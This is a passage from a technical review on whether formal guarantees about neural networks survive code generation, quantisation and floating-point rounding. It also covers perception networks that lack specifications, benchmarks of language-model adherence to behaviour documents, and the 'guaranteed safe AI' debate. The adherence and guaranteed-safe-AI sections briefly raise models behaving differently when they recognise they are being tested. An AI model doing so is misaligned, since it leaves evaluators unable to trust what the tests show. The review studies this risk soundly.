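| SL3 | The hardware resource for each operation, and the rounding rule | Nothing: the outputs agree bit for bit |

Even a formula at the lowest level can be ambiguous. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti give the example of max pooling, a layer that divides an image into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. When the windows don't fit the image exactly, the software pads the edges. The relevant setting in the training framework Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, whereas PyTorch, another framework, pads opposite edges equally.

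For a single row of pixels, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, and windows of two, the output of a max pooling layer depends on where the padding goes. With padding on the right, the windows are (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, padding), and the layer returns 5, 4, 3. With padding on both sides, the windows are (padding, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and it returns 1, 5, 4. A converter that translated "max pooling with padding" from one framework to the other by name would change the network, even though each framework behaves correctly.

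The ONNX file format does not fully meet even SL1. According to Valot and colleagues, its definitions of some operations lack critical details, and it records the type of each number without defining what happens when a result is too large for that type. A working group formed in 2024 is writing a formal semantics for a safety-related subset of ONNX but, according to Roy and colleagues, had announced no release date as of 2026. Until that semantics is released, anyone proving a theorem about a code generator that reads ONNX would have to define the format's semantics themselves, as Leroy had to for C. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti chose a rival format, NNEF, because its specification is more formal and requires the padding on each edge to be written out.

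The gap at SL1 could put the car in the wrong place on the road. Suppose an engineer stores the car's numbers as 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, with one unit standing for 0.07. A reading of 3.25 becomes 46. When x1 = 3.25 and x0 = −3.25, the controller computes x1 − 2·x0 as 46 + 92 = 138, which is out of range. On hardware where integers wrap around, the result is 138 − 256 = −118, or −8.26 in the original units, and the car steers hard in the wrong direction. On hardware that stops at the largest value, the result is 127, or 8.89. The network with the factor 0.9 then returns about 8.0 where the control law prescribes 9.75, and this error of about 1.75 still exceeds the tolerance of 1.25.

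The two highest levels matter because rounding depends on small decisions the compiler makes. A processor may have an instruction that computes x·y + z and rounds once, where separate multiply and add instructions would round twice. Some processors also keep intermediate results in registers with extra digits. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves a value to memory, the value loses those digits, so an unrelated change to the program could alter the network's output.

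An engineer who wants agreement at SL3 has to reconstruct all such decisions in the training software. Valot and colleagues consider this a great deal of work, and the result would be valid for only one version of software that changes often.

### An error budget for each metric

Valot and colleagues' definition of semantics preservation is of the prime-number kind and relies on the checks that the trained network has already passed. Each check compares a model's outputs with known correct answers on a test set, computes a metric such as the average error, and requires it to stay within a limit. The target model, which is the network as implemented on its final hardware and software, preserves the semantics if it implements the description and passes the same checks.

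The simplest way to establish this would be to repeat every check on the target. Valot and colleagues propose to divide the work so that the implementers need neither the metrics nor the correct answers. They need only show that the target model N′ stays within a tolerance ε of the trained network N. A budget for each metric makes the connection:

if metric(N) ≤ limit − budget, and |N′(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every sample x, then metric(N′) ≤ limit.

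For the average absolute error, the budget is easy to find. If t is the correct answer for a sample, then

|N′(x) − t| ≤ |N(x) − t| + |N′(x) − N(x)|.

The first term on the right averages 0.053 in one of their examples, and the second is never more than ε. The target model's average error is therefore at most 0.053 + ε. The limit is 0.07, so ε can be at most 0.017.

The same reasoning applies to ψ, the car controller's specification. The verified network leaves 0.275 of its tolerance unused, so the running program can deviate from the network by up to that amount and still satisfy ψ. Here, though, the inequality must hold for every permitted pair of readings, not just for a set of samples.

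When the output is a choice, there is no such formula. Valot and colleagues recompute the accuracy under the worst shifts of size ε in the scores for many values of ε, and take the largest value that keeps the accuracy above its limit. For networks that draw boxes around objects, they find the worst shift of the box's corners. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 and the network's box, which shares one corner with it, is 9 by 9. The overlap is 81%. An implementation error of 0.5 in each coordinate could shrink the network's box to 8.5 by 8.5 and the overlap to 72%. If a detection counts only above 75% overlap, the target model would miss an object that the trained network had found.

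Their main example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements over 16 time steps. They tested it on 4,288 samples against eight metrics. The strictest limit came from the coefficient of determination, R², which measures how much of the variation in the correct answers the network accounts for. The trained network scored 0.841 and the requirement was 0.83, which gave a tolerance of 0.008 under their formula. They then ran the network in several number formats.

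| Number format | Hardware | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (FP32) | Embedded PowerPC | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| BF16, a coarser 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |
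| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | No |

The size of a number format does not determine its precision or range. FP16 and BF16 use the same amount of memory, but FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, while BF16 keeps only 8 in exchange for a wider range.

The tolerance of 0.008 is too generous. Let e be the trained network's error on a sample and d the difference the implementation adds. The average squared error, on which R² depends, rises by the average of 2·e·d + d². Valot and colleagues bound this rise by ε² + 2ε·|average of e|, which is right if d is the same for every sample but can fail if d varies. For example, if two samples have errors of 1 and −1, the average of e is 0, so for ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.01. But if the implementation changes the errors to 1.1 and −1.1, the average squared error rises by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21.

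A bound that holds in every case uses the average size of the errors, which is 0.053 in the helicopter example. Their signed average is only −0.017 because positive and negative errors partly cancel. With the published figures, using the average size reduces the tolerance from 0.008 to about 0.003. FP16 would then have no margin, but the FP32 program on the embedded processor would still be thousands of times below the limit, so the most important result still holds.

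That result comes from a sample, so it is not a proof. If the samples are independent and resemble the inputs in flight, finding all 4,288 within the tolerance shows with 95% confidence that at most about 0.07% of inputs exceed it. The very large margin makes a violation unlikely, but it gives no assurance about an input unlike any in the test set. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the threshold to future work and doubt that a test set chosen to measure accuracy is the right one for finding implementation errors.

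The chain of tools also has unproved links. None of the code generators considered could handle the network's recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, so the network was rebuilt by hand in SCADE, which then generated the C code. Two automatic generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, produced C for a second, simpler network that estimates loads on the aircraft. On the embedded processor, the outputs of both programs came within 0.0000007 of the trained network's on 2,000 samples. The C was compiled with a conventional compiler, without optimisation. CompCert, which also targets the PowerPC, could replace that compiler as the last link in the chain.

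### When a proof over real numbers fails

The output layer HardNet shows how a theorem about real numbers can be false of the program. In exact arithmetic, it keeps the car's correction within 1.2 of the prescribed correction z, whatever the weights. When the network's output f is above the upper limit u, the layer's formula reduces to f − (f − u). Take z = 9.75, so that u = 10.95, and suppose badly trained weights produce f = 1,000,000,000. The layer should return

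f − (f − u) = 10.95.

In FP32, numbers near 1,000,000,000 are 64 apart. The difference f − u is 999,999,989.05, which rounds back to 1,000,000,000, so the layer returns 0. The car needs a correction of 9.75 but gets none, and ψ fails. If the program grouped the same terms as (f − f) + u, it would return 10.95. An engineer can avoid the problem by comparing f with the limits and returning u directly when f is larger than u.

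Such failures do not need huge numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|).

For x ≥ 0, the exact value of x/(1 + x) never falls as x rises. In FP32, however, the computed value is 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so 1 + 15.00000286 has to be rounded. It rounds up, which makes the denominator grow by more than the numerator.

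A network that is monotone by construction may not stay monotone in floating point. Rounding alone never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network without negative weights stays monotone if it always adds in the same order. If SoftSign replaces ReLU, the proof of monotonicity still holds for real numbers, but the running program may not be monotone.

For a small network, an engineer can extend the guarantee to the running program with a rounding analysis. For example, the car's network, 0.9·ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), runs in FP32 on readings that are already 32-bit numbers. Each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Doubling x0 is exact. For positive z, errors can enter in three places: the subtraction x1 − 2·x0, the stored value of 0.9, and the multiplication. Together they produce a relative error of at most about 0.00000018. The output is no larger than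 8.775, so the absolute error is at most about 0.0000016. For negative z, only the subtraction can round. The program therefore deviates from the control law by at most 0.9750016, and ψ holds for it as well as for the network over real numbers.

Verifiers could use the same method for larger networks by proving a slightly stricter property over the real numbers, which leaves a margin for rounding error. The margin needed grows with the number of terms in each sum. When a program adds n numbers in FP32, in any order, the error is at most (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this is at most about 0.06. Later layers can magnify the error, so for a deep network the bound may become too loose to use, like the interval bounds that verifiers have to refine.

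Quantisation, which means storing numbers in fewer bits, uses up more of the tolerance. With 8-bit integers and one unit standing for 0.08, each stored reading of the car may be off by 0.04, so x1 − 2·x0 may be off by 0.12. The largest possible value is now 41 + 82 = 123, so nothing overflows. Allowing another 0.04 for rounding the output, the deviation is at most

0.975 + 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.04 = 1.123,

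which is within 1.25. With 7 bits and a unit of 0.16, the bound rises to 1.271. The controller might still be safe, but this calculation no longer proves it.

Coarser numbers can also make the program easier to verify. The 8-bit controller can receive only 83 different values for each of its two readings, so an engineer can run all 6,889 pairs on the actual processor. With FP16 readings there are about 1.2 billion permitted pairs, which a computer can still test. Testing every pair covers rounding, instruction choice and compiler errors without any theory of how they arise. With FP32 readings there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs, too many to test, so the engineer needs a proof again.

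People who control a conversion or quantisation step can also abuse it, so engineers should verify the converted network even when they trust the original.

### Verifying the C program itself

Tools for verifying C programs already model floating-point arithmetic, memory and overflow. In principle, an engineer could give such a tool the generated code for a network, with ψ as an assertion, and not have to settle what the exported file means. Manino and colleagues tested this approach on their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 verification problems in C, from single functions such as the exponential to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The required property holds in 450 of the problems and fails in 462.

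Manino and colleagues needed the correct answers in advance to grade the tools. For functions of one variable, they checked every possible 32-bit input. For other problems, they built networks whose behaviour they could work out mathematically. For networks from the verification competition, they ran the known counterexamples on the generated C code and removed 2 of 208 problems for which no counterexample worked. There is no comparable test for the competition's proofs, so for those problems the benchmark relies on verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic.

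Eight tools had 15 minutes of processor time for each problem. On average they gave the right answer to 11% of the problems and a wrong one to 3%, and did not settle the rest. Roughly one in five of the answers they gave was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues suspected that missing definitions of functions such as the exponential might be limiting the tools, but supplying full source code for these functions made little difference.

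The main comparison used 2024 versions of the tools, and newer ones may do better. Most tools improved greatly after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, and the current version has been part of the annual software verification competition since 2026. But for now, a specialised verifier can settle questions about networks hundreds of times larger than those these tools struggle with. The practical route is to prove the property with a network verifier and then bound or test the difference between that network and the program.

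### Tensor compilers and networks on several processors

The guarantee is easier to carry over to embedded C for one processor than to the code for larger networks, which run on graphics processors and other accelerators. A tensor compiler produces that code. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The compiler merges operations, reorders loops and splits arrays into blocks that fit the hardware's memory.

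The method of CompCert suits this well, because a proof can treat each rewriting rule as one case and cover arrays of every size. Consider a common rule for a layer that computes w·x + b, followed by a normalisation step that multiplies by a and adds c:

a·(w·x + b) + c = (a·w)·x + (a·b + c).

The compiler calculates a·w and a·b + c in advance, which saves a step each time the network runs. The proof takes one line of algebra and applies to every network that contains this pattern. By contrast, Manino and colleagues cite a study in which general software verifiers could not prove that two matrix multiplication algorithms agree once the arrays were larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Those tools have to reconstruct from the finished code why the algorithms agree.

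But the algebra is about real numbers, and the two sides of the rule round differently. The designer of a verified tensor compiler can restrict it to changes that leave every rounded result the same, such as computing independent outputs in a different order. This keeps the exact theorem but gives up some of the most useful optimisations. Alternatively, the designer can attach an error function to each rule, as Westbrook and Chaudhuri proposed for approximate programs, and show that the combined error stays within the tolerance.

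When a network is too large for one device, engineers divide its layers or individual matrices among several. Suppose two devices each hold half the weights of a unit and compute partial sums p and q. A proof that the divided network matches the original can use the same kind of relation as a simulation proof, in this case that the original sum equals p + q. If the program adds the partial sums and then applies ReLU, the result is correct by this relation. If it applies ReLU on each device before adding, the proof fails because the results can differ. With p = 3 and q = −2, the original unit returns 1, but the divided one returns 3.

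Gauffriau and colleagues prove a related result for networks split across the parts of an embedded platform. They model the network as a Petri net, a diagram in which a token marks each value that is ready and an operation can run once all its inputs have tokens. They show that the pieces, which exchange data, behave like the undivided network. This rules out operations starting before their inputs arrive or using the wrong inputs. The proof does not cover rounding, which can change when splitting the network alters the order in which numbers are added.

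### When the same input gives different outputs

The preservation equation assumes that run(gen(N), i) is a single value, which may not be true on large servers. A language model server usually processes requests from many users in a batch, and how the software divides the sums among the processor's parts can depend on the size of the batch. The same request can then give slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

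Small differences in a language model's scores can lead to very different text. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Even if the software always takes the token with the highest score, two candidates may be so close that rounding decides between them. If two runs of the same request choose different tokens, their answers may have little in common from there on, so testing a request once doesn't establish what the server will return the next time.

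One remedy is to let a network's semantics allow every order of addition, as Leroy does with the choices that C leaves open. The target model would be correct if each of its outputs came from some permitted order, and a proof of ψ would have to cover every permitted order. The error bound for sums meets this requirement because it holds for any order. Such a bound would be enough for the car, since a small change in the correction moves the car only slightly, but it is not enough for generated text, because keeping the differences in scores small does not limit how far two answers can diverge.

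The other remedy is to make the program deterministic by having it add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which usually makes it slower. Aviation engineers are likely to prefer this where they can. In existing practice, certifiers expect a program's schedule and memory use to be fixed in advance, and EASA warns that graphics processors can have interference and non-deterministic behaviour that its current hardware guidance does not cover.

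## Components whose intended behaviour has no formal specification

The car controller can have a specification because it receives distances. Suppose a camera replaces the sensor, and a second network N turns each picture into a distance from the centre line. The proof about the controller still works if these readings are never off by more than 0.25, so that becomes the requirement on N:

for every scene s: |N(camera(s)) − position(s)| ≤ 0.25.

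Here position(s) is the car's true distance from the centre in scene s, and camera(s) is the picture the camera takes there. To prove the property, an engineer has to define camera(s) for every road, shadow and speck of dirt on the lens. Writing the specification over pixels alone doesn't help, because no formula over pixels defines "centre line", "runway" or "pedestrian".

Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot formally specify the behaviour they want. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither text nor modelling techniques can capture every way a runway might look across different weather, lighting and sensors. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, hoping that these will complete the requirements.

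### A runway in 128 numbers

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case for the FAA. The system is hypothetical, and the report is not FAA policy. After touchdown, a network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and the flight management system uses these estimates to steer. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system belongs to level A, which the draft standard ED-324 excludes for now.

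The images come from a flight simulator and show one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels, and divides it into 128 boxes. It averages the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels in each box, so the network receives only 128 numbers. The developers simplified the images this much to analyse the network with Marabou. If two scenes with different correct answers produce the same 128 numbers, no network can give the correct answer for both. A proof about the network would not reveal this problem, because the information is lost before the network runs.

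Paul and colleagues write example requirements for the system. One requires the perception subsystem to compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing. The next requires the same of the network, provided that a filter has accepted the image. Neither includes a tolerance, so it is unclear whether an estimate 5 degrees off satisfies them. The most detailed requirement is about the training data, which must include every known kind of natural variation that can affect the output. The training examples therefore partly specify the network's intended behaviour, whereas a requirement on a compiler would never concern the examples its developers had looked at.

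### Robustness around known images

Local robustness can be specified without a formula for the right answer, but even a network that always gives the same answer satisfies it. Combining it with a labelled image makes it more useful. If the network's output on a labelled image a is within η of the label, and changing each pixel of a by at most r moves the output by at most δ, then the output on every image produced by such changes is within η + δ of a's label.

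But the label is only correct for the image a. An image close to a may show the aircraft slightly further to the left, which makes its correct answer slightly different. If the engineer makes r large enough to include images with clearly different answers, a robust network has to get some of them wrong.

Small regions, though, exclude ordinary changes of scene. Suppose a verifier has proved robustness for changes of up to 0.05 in each of the 128 numbers, which range from 0 to 1. A shadow across half the image lowers the numbers there by 0.2. The preprocessing keeps the average of all the numbers at 0.5, so it adds 0.1 to each, leaving the shaded half 0.1 darker than before and the other half 0.1 brighter. Every number has changed by twice the proved limit, although the aircraft hasn't moved.

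Each region of this size contains about 10⁻¹²⁸ of all possible inputs, so proofs around all 26,396 test images would cover less than 10⁻¹²³ of those inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are noise that no camera would produce, but an engineer could not identify the others without a definition of a runway image, which nobody has.

### Labelled images and camera models

Labelled images give the right answer for particular inputs. The developers trained five networks on different parts of the data, and Paul and colleagues report how each performed under every condition. The errors below are mean squared errors, summed over the two outputs.

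| Training images | Error on morning images | Error on overcast images | Error on night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The first network's error is about 45 times as large at night as in the morning, which can't be seen from the morning results alone. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the table can't show how that network would perform in fog, on snow or on another runway. Statistical bounds have the same limit because they apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the test images.

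A model of the camera could replace the sample with a formula. Suppose the car's camera has two pixels and looks down at a road with one bright line. When the car is p to the right of the line, the left pixel has the value b·(3 + p)/6 and the right pixel b·(3 − p)/6, where b is the brightness of the daylight, between 0 and 1. A network that returns 3·(left − right) then computes b·p, which differs from the true position p by (1 − b)·|p|. Since the car is never more than 3 from the line, this proves that the error stays within 0.25 at every position whenever b is at least 11/12.

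Suppose a puddle reflects the sun and adds 0.1 to the left pixel. The network's reading rises by 0.3, which breaks the limit. The proof is still valid for the formula, but the formula doesn't include reflections from puddles. A flight simulator models the camera in far more detail, but it is a large program that a network verifier can't analyse, so engineers use it to generate samples. They then have to show separately that real images resemble the simulated ones.

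### Requirements on the surrounding system

If nobody can rule out wrong estimates, the rest of the system has to cope with them. Paul and colleagues base their safety argument on three properties. Intent means the written requirements capture what people want, correctness means the product meets those requirements, and innocuity means anything in the product beyond them does no unacceptable harm. Engineers cannot trace weights back to requirements, so Paul and colleagues count any output that could contribute to an accident as a failure. They ask for a requirement, on either the network or the software after it, to deal with each failure.

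The example uses three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. The benefit depends on whether the networks fail independently. If each gives a wrong estimate 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If darkness causes errors in all three at once, that figure rises to 1%, and three similar wrong estimates would not trigger the announcement.

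The announcement also replaces a wrong estimate with no estimate, and the hazard analysis classifies the loss of steering data as catastrophic too. A pilot could take over in one of the two versions of the system, but the other has no pilot. Paul and colleagues list several problems still to solve, including detecting failures at runtime, defining an abnormal image for the filter, and quantifying a network's probability of failure.

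### Behaviour documents for language models

Developers of language models describe the behaviour they want in long prose documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec has no formal semantics of the kind that Leroy gives C. Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution, is 30,000 words long, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026).

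In nearly all studies of adherence, researchers split the document into separate rules, use a language model to help write requests that test each rule, and have another model grade the responses. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 118 rules from three developers, with 20 requests per rule. When each developer's own models did the grading, Anthropic's models complied with their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

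*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 requests to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response complies if its median score is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each request comes with a short note explaining what compliance means in that case, written with a model's help and checked by a person. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough, but that the notes make the grading more accurate.

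*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* uses harder tests, in which an auditing agent pressures the model over several turns. It divides Anthropic's document into 205 rules and OpenAI's into 197. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't establish whether the improvement comes from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising when they are being tested.

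These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers count failures. GPT-5.2 broke the rules in 3.6% of cases under pressure, while the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking fell short on 13% of OpenAI's simple, everyday requests. In OpenAI's test, a score of 5 out of 7 counts as a failure, which is a more plausible explanation for the gap than the newer model being that much worse on easier requests.

### Disagreement over what the rules mean

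Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in model specifications. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values and collected responses from 12 models. They also had three models from different developers grade five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five broke the rules on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed greatly, compared with 0.7% of those where they responded alike. One would expect at least one of such varied responses to comply, so failure by all five suggests that the document may be at fault.

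Some of the document's rules conflict. One requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. For some requests, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule about intentions. If no response to a request can satisfy the document, no one can prove that a model always satisfies it.

The graders also disagreed about what the rules mean. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 found that the response complied because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet found that it didn't comply, because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. Over 5,000 responses, two graders agreed about 72% of the time on average. They flagged about 40% of responses as problematic, and graders who did that at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²).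 The usual measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, gives credit only for agreement beyond chance:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules and few from oversight.

A grader can also follow a rule's wording too closely. Under one of OpenAI's rules, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life.

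These studies test adherence but do not prove it, for two reasons. They sample a few hundred or a few hundred thousand requests from a practically unlimited number. Even covering every request would not amount to a proof, because the grader is itself a trained network, and its output determines what the document means in each case. When a developer's own model does the grading, the problem resembles that of a code generator whose output defines the meaning of its source. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* treats how to evaluate adherence as an open question. It distinguishes evidence about a model's behaviour from evidence about the developer's process, much as one can check a compiler's output or the compiler itself. For these documents, neither kind of evidence amounts to a proof.

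### Asking for a program and a proof

A language model can still help provide an exact guarantee if it produces output that a checker can verify. An engineer writes a formal specification, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the pair. This is proof-carrying code with a language model as the producer. The model is no longer involved once the checker has accepted the program.

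*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested language models on this. They solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, where automatic solvers do much of the proving, 44.2% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean, where the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Success rates vary greatly with the choice of tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages and reported success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

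Models have improved quickly on DafnyBench, a fixed set of tasks in which a model is given a finished program and must restore the missing hints that the verifier needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model's success rate rose from about 68% to about 89%, and about 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested. The thesis notes that the benchmark does not fully test whether models can repair a faulty specification.

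*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) uses the same division of labour inside a compiler. Its model rewrites functions so that the program computes an argument only when something needs it. This saves time if the program rarely uses the argument, but it changes the program's behaviour if, for instance, computing the argument also prints a message, so a tool called Alive2 compares each rewritten function with the original. If the check fails, the model gets the error report and tries again.

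Nineteen programs failed at first, 17 of them only because of syntax errors, and the model fixed all of them within two to nine rounds. Singh and colleagues observed no change of meaning in any accepted program. But the check did not cover speed, and the programs took on average nearly twice as long to run as those from Wyvern, the hand-written optimiser that supplied the training examples. Alive2 also examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it could miss an error that appears later.

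### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

These benchmarks understate what the best models can now prove. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version Lean could check existed a day later. Few software projects need a proof nearly as hard, but most software lacks a precise statement of what it should do, whereas mathematicians had settled on a precise statement of the conjecture decades before it was proved.

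A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program that returns a zero for each input item satisfies both conditions. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker would accept valid proofs that the first two programs meet their specifications, just as it would for a program that meets the full one.

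A specification can also be wrong without being weak. If the car's engineer mixes up a sign and asks for 2·x0 − x1 instead of x1 − 2·x0, a model can write that program and prove it correct. Say the wind has moved the car from 0 to 1. The program returns 2, the car is already drifting by 1 per step, and its next position is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is off the road. If the engineer tried to prove that the specification keeps the car on the road, the proof would fail and reveal the mistake. But that proof depends on the requirement that the car stay on the road and on the model of how the car moves, and people still have to judge whether those are right.

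### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on this arrangement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The car is a small example. Its update rules are the world model, staying within 3 of the centre is the safety specification, and a network verifier and a proof assistant together supply the proof.

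The case for this approach is that tests can't show a catastrophic action is rare enough, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof covers every action the world model allows for, whatever led the network to choose it. Researchers have since been building the tools. Komendantskaya, whose research has support from the British grant Mathematics for Safe AI, argues that languages such as Vehicle need to connect to provers that can handle differential equations and probability, since realistic models of physical systems use both.

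A proof applies to a symbolic model, not to the world. Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the dangers people worry about most are too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in 2025 that "guaranteed" was never meant to be absolute, since any guarantee is relative to the world model and the specification. On this view, stating the assumptions is an advantage because other people can examine them and instruments can monitor for violations.

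The car example shows the limits of such monitoring. The car's next position is s + e − 2e′ + d, where s is the wind shift, e and e′ are sensor errors, and d is the controller's deviation, which the software can calculate. The next reading adds one more sensor error. If the wind shift is at most 1 and each sensor error is at most 0.25, the reading minus d must lie between −2 and 2, so a value outside that range proves that an assumption has failed. With no other errors, a wind shift of 2.5 gives a reading of 2.5, and the software can switch to an emergency procedure while the car is still on the road. However, a shift of 4 carries the car off the road before the software can detect it from a reading.

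The dispute over specifications is harder to settle. To prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful, someone would have to define harm and model what each sequence does in a living body. Supporters can answer that a narrower rule is worth proving, such as that the synthesizer never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers. An engineer could write that rule today and prove that the synthesizer follows it. A critic can reply that the rule permits a new pathogen that is not on the list, which is what people fear a more capable AI might design. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would block the new pathogen, but it would also block every new medicine.

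Dickson also doubted that AI would make this kind of modelling much easier before people needed it. AI has since made proofs far easier to obtain, which weakens the objection where the model and specification are already good. Supporters expect AI to help write models and specifications too, with people auditing the results. But a checker can't determine whether a world model leaves out the puddle that blinds the camera, so the auditors have to compare the model with the world.
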